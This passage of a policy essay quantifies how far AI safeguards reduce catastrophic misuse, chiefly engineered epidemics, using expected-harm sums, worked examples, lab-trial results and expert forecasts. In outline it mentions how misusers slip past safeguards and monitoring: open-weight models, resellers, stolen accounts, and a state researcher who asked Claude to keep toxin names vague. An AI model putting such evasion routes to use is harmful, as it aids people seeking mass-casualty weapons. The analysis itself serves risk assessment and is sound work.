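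Such arrangements mostly don't cover open-weight models, because nobody controls access to those models after release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### Is prevention practical?

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) writes that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". He thinks that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already powerful enough for many purposes. He recommends focusing on the effects of misuse instead.

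This is persuasive for tasks that open models already do well, such as writing deceptive emails, but less so for the most dangerous tasks, because Rescorla himself notes that the most capable models are all closed. "Prevent" is also a demanding standard. Safeguards did not stop the bird flu researcher, but they left the researcher with much less capable help.

The other reply is that identity checks and monitoring can expose an attacker, and a large budget doesn't remove that risk. A state that asks a foreign company's model for help with a secret project is telling that company what its scientists are working on. One researcher in a national programme had Claude help write quarterly progress reports on redesigned toxins and told it to keep the toxins' identities vague, but Anthropic still learned about the work. In the case of the covert platform, Anthropic passed its findings to government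 authorities. A government that could easily get past a filter might still be unwilling to risk exposure.

It is hard to judge how much this deters states. The researchers in these cases used Claude despite the risk, perhaps because they thought they would not be identified. Resellers and stolen accounts hide users' identities, and Anthropic chose not to name the institutions it found. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated actors may use open models or other providers to avoid being watched. If they do, monitoring has still set them back by several months of AI progress, but investigators can no longer observe them.

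Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that filters alone can't prevent misuse, because the same request may come from someone developing a medicine or a weapon. It wants to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. This would keep out anonymous customers of resellers, but a state could apply through a respectable institute. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could answer a vetting interview honestly and be approved.

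## How much does deterring the typical attacker reduce expected harm?

A safeguard may keep out nearly every amateur and hardly any state scientists. Amateurs presumably far outnumber state scientists, so a developer who counts attempts will conclude that the safeguard works very well. But expected harm also depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage it would do. To allow for this, we can work out the harm for each type of attacker and add up the results:

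expected harm = Σ (n × q × p × D)

Here n is the number of people of one type who would try if there were no safeguard, q is the share of them who still try, p is their chance of success and D is the damage from each success.

### A thousand would-be attackers

In this invented example, 1,000 people a year want to use an AI system to cause a catastrophe. Of these, 990 are novices with a 0.01 percent chance of success each, and ten are capable actors with a 1 percent chance each. A new safeguard deters 95 percent of the novices and 5 percent of the capable actors. Every success does the same damage, so we only need to count successes.

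| | Novices | Capable actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without the safeguard | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attempts with the safeguard | 49.5 | 9.5 | 59 |
| Expected successes without the safeguard | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.199 |
| Expected successes with the safeguard | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.100 |

The safeguard reduces attempts by 94 percent but expected successes by only about 50 percent. Before it was added, the novices made 99 percent of the attempts but accounted for only half of the expected successes. It prevents nearly all of the novices' expected successes but has almost no effect on those of other attackers.

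A second safeguard that deterred the same shares of the remaining attackers would reduce the expected number of successful attacks by less than 10 percent, because 95 percent of the remaining risk comes from capable actors.

### Total risk or added risk?

The calculation so far assumes that anyone the safeguard deters abandons the attack, but some would continue with textbooks and search engines. Suppose that without AI each novice would have a 0.001 percent chance of success and each capable actor a 0.9 percent chance. AI then makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed but helps a capable actor only slightly. Anyone who gives up on the AI system returns to the chance they would have had without it.

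| Expected successes per year | Novices | Capable actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.0099 | 0.0900 | 0.0999 |
| With unprotected AI | 0.0990 | 0.1000 | 0.1990 |
| With safeguarded AI | 0.0144 | 0.0995 | 0.1139 |
| Added by unprotected AI | 0.0891 | 0.0100 | 0.0991 |
| Added by safeguarded AI | 0.0045 | 0.0095 | 0.0140 |

The safeguard removes about 86 percent of the risk that AI adds. Total risk falls by only 43 percent, because most of the remaining risk existed before AI. A developer could honestly report either figure, or say that the safeguard stops 94 percent of AI-assisted attempts.

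The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is about added risk, so 86 percent is the relevant figure. That focus is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, since it can't remove dangers that exist anyway. A government needs the total risk if it wants to know how likely an attack is.

A safety threshold limits the amount of harm, not the percentage removed, so even the better figure doesn't show whether the model is safe enough. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, the safeguarded system would still add about 140 expected deaths a year.

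The 86 percent also depends on who gains most from AI. We can keep the chances with AI the same and change only the chances without it, to 0.009 percent for novices and 0.2 percent for capable actors. Now the capable actors get most of the benefit, and the same safeguard removes only 15 percent of the added risk. In general, the reduction is an average of the two deterrence rates, weighted by each group's share of the added risk:

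reduction = 95% × (novices' share) + 5% × (capable actors' share)

The tests of Mythos 5 in the previous section suggest that capable actors may account for a large share of expected harm. But there are far more novices, so a small gain for each of them could still add up to more expected harm in total.

### Filling in the sum for real

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, calculates a sum of this kind for one danger, an epidemic that a lone attacker or very small group starts with a laboratory-made virus. He divides the people who could afford to try into three types. He then compares a baseline with a scenario in which a hypothetical AI system coaches users through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack.

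| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

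He also allows for attackers who fail outside the laboratory, for example because the police find them, and for viruses that don't spread. With AI, his central estimate of the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90 percent range with AI is very wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI.

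Multiplying his central estimates for each type gives a rough idea of where the risk comes from, though his published totals come from simulations and differ somewhat. Biology PhDs account for about 70 percent of the baseline risk but only about 10 percent of the increase from AI. A safeguard that kept the AI's help from 95 percent of people without such a PhD and 5 percent of those with one would remove about 86 percent of the increase, as in the invented example. It would also cut total risk by about 75 percent, much more than in that example, because here AI accounts for most of the total risk.

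Righetti partly assumes that novices gain most from AI, because he defines the hypothetical system as one that enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus. His result is therefore limited evidence for that claim. He also leaves out states and larger organisations, so his calculation excludes the expert teams that Anthropic worries about. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, he accounts for the possibility that AI might encourage more people to try. In his estimates, AI doubles the rate of attempts among people without a biology PhD.

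### A few attacks cause most of the deaths

The thousand-attacker example treated every success as equally damaging, but the damage from terrorist attacks has varied greatly. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzes a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. The 9,101 fatal attacks in it killed an average of 4.35 people each, but the deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749.

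The standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around the average, was 31.58. The New York attack was therefore about 87 standard deviations above the average. If deaths per attack followed a normal distribution, as people's heights roughly do, we would never expect to see anything like it. Clauset and colleagues found that attacks with at least 12 deaths instead follow a power law, in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to

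x^(−2.38)

Under this rule, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that events far larger than the average are uncommon but not negligible. According to the fitted curve, the database should contain about 0.3 attacks as deadly as the one in New York, so such an attack was unlikely in those 38 years, but not extraordinarily so.

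Only 547 of the attacks, or 6 percent, killed 12 or more people, but the fitted curve implies that they caused roughly 60 percent of the deaths. A measure that prevented every smaller attack and none of these would have reduced the number of deadly attacks by 94 percent but the number of deaths by only about 40 percent. Studying the typical attack, which killed one or two people, could therefore reveal little about the attacks that caused most of the deaths.

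The safeguard in the example does worse if the attackers it fails to deter are the most destructive. Suppose a successful attack by a capable actor causes ten times as much damage as one by a novice. The safeguard then removes 47 percent of the added risk instead of 86 percent. If the attackers who give up on AI don't try another method, total harm falls by 13 percent instead of 50 percent.

We don't know that capable actors would cause ten times as much damage, and we can't infer it from the power law, which describes the sizes of attacks, not who carried them out. Most of the attacks in the database were also nothing like the ones AI developers fear. Clauset's later paper, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), reports that the pattern holds within individual weapon types, but not within individual regions or tactics. It would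 be risky to extend the same curve to a kind of attack that has never happened.

### What a laboratory trial can measure

The chance of success is the easiest input to test, because researchers can give people a harmless version of the task and count how many complete it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

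Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). So few people in either group succeeded that this result doesn't show AI was useless. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter as likely to making it more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

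There were some signs that AI helped. People who had it had a higher success rate at growing cells, 69 percent compared with 55 percent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

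If the example used such a result, with AI making novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed instead of ten times, novices would account for less of the added risk. The safeguard would then remove about 72 percent of that risk instead of 86 percent. This is only an illustration, because a real project needs many tasks to work in sequence, and a small advantage at each could multiply.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining a laboratory and materials and joining the tasks into one continuous project. But it may understate how much AI could help an attacker, because the models were weaker than today's and a person who was better at using them might have got more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

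A trial like this also can't measure how much time attackers would be willing to spend. The participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, so most of them kept coming. They attended 39 sessions totaling 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The result therefore shows the chance of success for only that amount of time, and it can't show how many would-be killers would put in that much time unpaid and in secret.

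### What can we learn from attempts that failed?

If nobody has succeeded in a given number of attempts, the record puts an upper limit on the chance of success. Suppose each of n independent attempts has the same chance p. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

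Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three and use it when a drug trial has found no cases of a feared side effect. It works well for more than about 30 attempts.

| Failed attempts | Highest chance of success the record allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If all ten capable actors failed in a year, we could conclude only that each had less than about a 26 percent chance of success, while the true figure in the example is 1 percent. We would need about 300 failures by people like them to establish that their chance was no higher than 1 percent, and 30,000 failures by novices to do the same for the novices' own figure.

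We would learn almost nothing about the capable actors by pooling everyone's attempts, because 99 percent of the failures would come from novices. A thousand failures in a row would give a tighter limit, 0.3 percent per attempt, but only on the average chance of success. With the unprotected AI system in the example, there is an 82 percent chance that all 1,000 attempts in a given year fail, so we should expect no successes that year even when capable actors pose half of the risk.

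*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. The matching question for terrorism is how many attempts went unrecorded, because unrecorded failures would make the true limit lower than the one we calculate.

The rule also assumes that attempts are independent and alike, but past attempts with unconventional weapons were not. Aum's biological attacks seem to have failed repeatedly for the same reasons, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of failures by unrelated groups. The limit applies only to the tools those people had, so a group's failure without AI, or with an older model, is little evidence about its chances with a better model.

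### How long would they keep trying?

Righetti found no direct data on how long people who want to start an epidemic would keep trying, so he pieced together an estimate from terrorist cases, including bomb plots, and a survey of experts. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

He estimates that of the attackers who put in at least a month, 32 percent would last three months, 16 percent six months, 8 percent a year and 4 percent two years. The share halves each time the duration doubles, so roughly 1/t of them would last t months. The attackers who have lasted longest are therefore the least likely to quit in any given month, which is not true of the exponential curve we used for the safety case.

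The difference affects how much credit a safeguard deserves for causing delay. If a project takes m months and the safeguard adds E months, the number of attackers who last to the end is multiplied by

m / (m + E)

A given delay deters a smaller share of attackers from longer projects. A two-month delay, for example, would stop 40 percent of the people who could finish a three-month project, but only 14 percent of those who could finish a year-long one.

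Attackers who persist are also more likely to succeed. Experts in the survey thought a science graduate had about a 0.8 percent chance of making a virus after three months of effort and a 7 percent chance after a year. Righetti calculates that people who put in at least a year would account for 63 percent of the science graduates' successes, although fewer than one in ten attackers would last that long. The typical attacker in this estimate gives up within three months and contributes very little to the risk.

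These figures are very uncertain. The share who would last two years could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent, depending on the method. Righetti is even less sure how many people would want to start an epidemic. A comparison with known biological plots suggests about 0.01 per million science graduates a year, while one with plots to assassinate US presidents suggests 0.1 per million. Expected harm is proportional to this rate, so the choice between two fairly sensible comparisons changes the estimate tenfold.

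### Asking experts

When there is this little data, researchers often ask experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

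| Situation | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the total risk falls by 68 percent and the added risk by about 90 percent. Not all of this reduction is due to AI companies, because the final estimate assumes protection against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models, and a law that makes DNA suppliers check their customers and orders. The summary doesn't give the effect of jailbreak protection alone.

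Most of the experts on the panel thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers implied a risk of 1.5 percent once AI reached that level.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a different panel of 77 forecasters after that test result, and their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. This panel used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, which should have raised its estimate if anything. Its members may have thought the virology test was a poor guide to real danger, in which case the first panel's 1.5 percent is weaker evidence than it seems.

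The forecasters also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Their median guess was that 12 percent of the novices without AI and 27 percent of those with it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists did worst, with median guesses of 30 and 40 percent. So experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. We can't correct both errors by raising or lowering all their estimates.

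A median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of the second panel put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. After the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but people who have seen each other's answers may converge without becoming more accurate.

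None of these forecasts directly measures how much effort or expense attackers would accept. A forecaster who expects safeguards to bring the risk down to 0.4 percent must have some view of how many attackers would give up, but the estimate also depends on views about jailbreaks, DNA suppliers and much else. The outbreak figures in the second survey also include accidents, which harder-to-evade safeguards would not deter.

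### Assuming the worst

A developer could avoid estimating persistence by assuming that nobody gives up. Every q in the sum is then 1, and safeguards get credit only for attempts they prevent. Clauset and colleagues similarly say that someone who doesn't know accurately how severe attacks tend to be might adopt the "short-sighted but rational" policy of treating every attack as severe.

The example with 10,000 deaths per success shows the drawback of this caution. If the safeguard works only by deterring people, the worst-case assumption is that it has no effect, which raises the estimate of expected deaths the AI system adds from 140 a year to 991. A developer with a threshold of 200 would then have to withhold the system, however much it improved the safeguard. A developer that applied this assumption consistently would have to withhold every system that was dangerous without safeguards,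 unless it could show that the safeguards stopped people who never gave up.

It may be enough to assume the worst only about the capable actors. If none of them gives up, expected added deaths rise from 140 to about 145, because the safeguard was deterring few of them. The developer then doesn't need to know how patient states and organised groups are, as long as AI gives them little extra help. This wouldn't work in the version where capable actors gain most from AI, because they alone would then add 800 expected deaths a year.

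The developer still needs to estimate what share of novices the safeguard would deter. To keep the total below 200 expected deaths, that share must be at least 89 percent. At 80 percent, the system would add about 278 expected deaths and fail the test. None of the evidence on how long would-be mass killers persist is precise enough to distinguish 80 percent from 89 percent.
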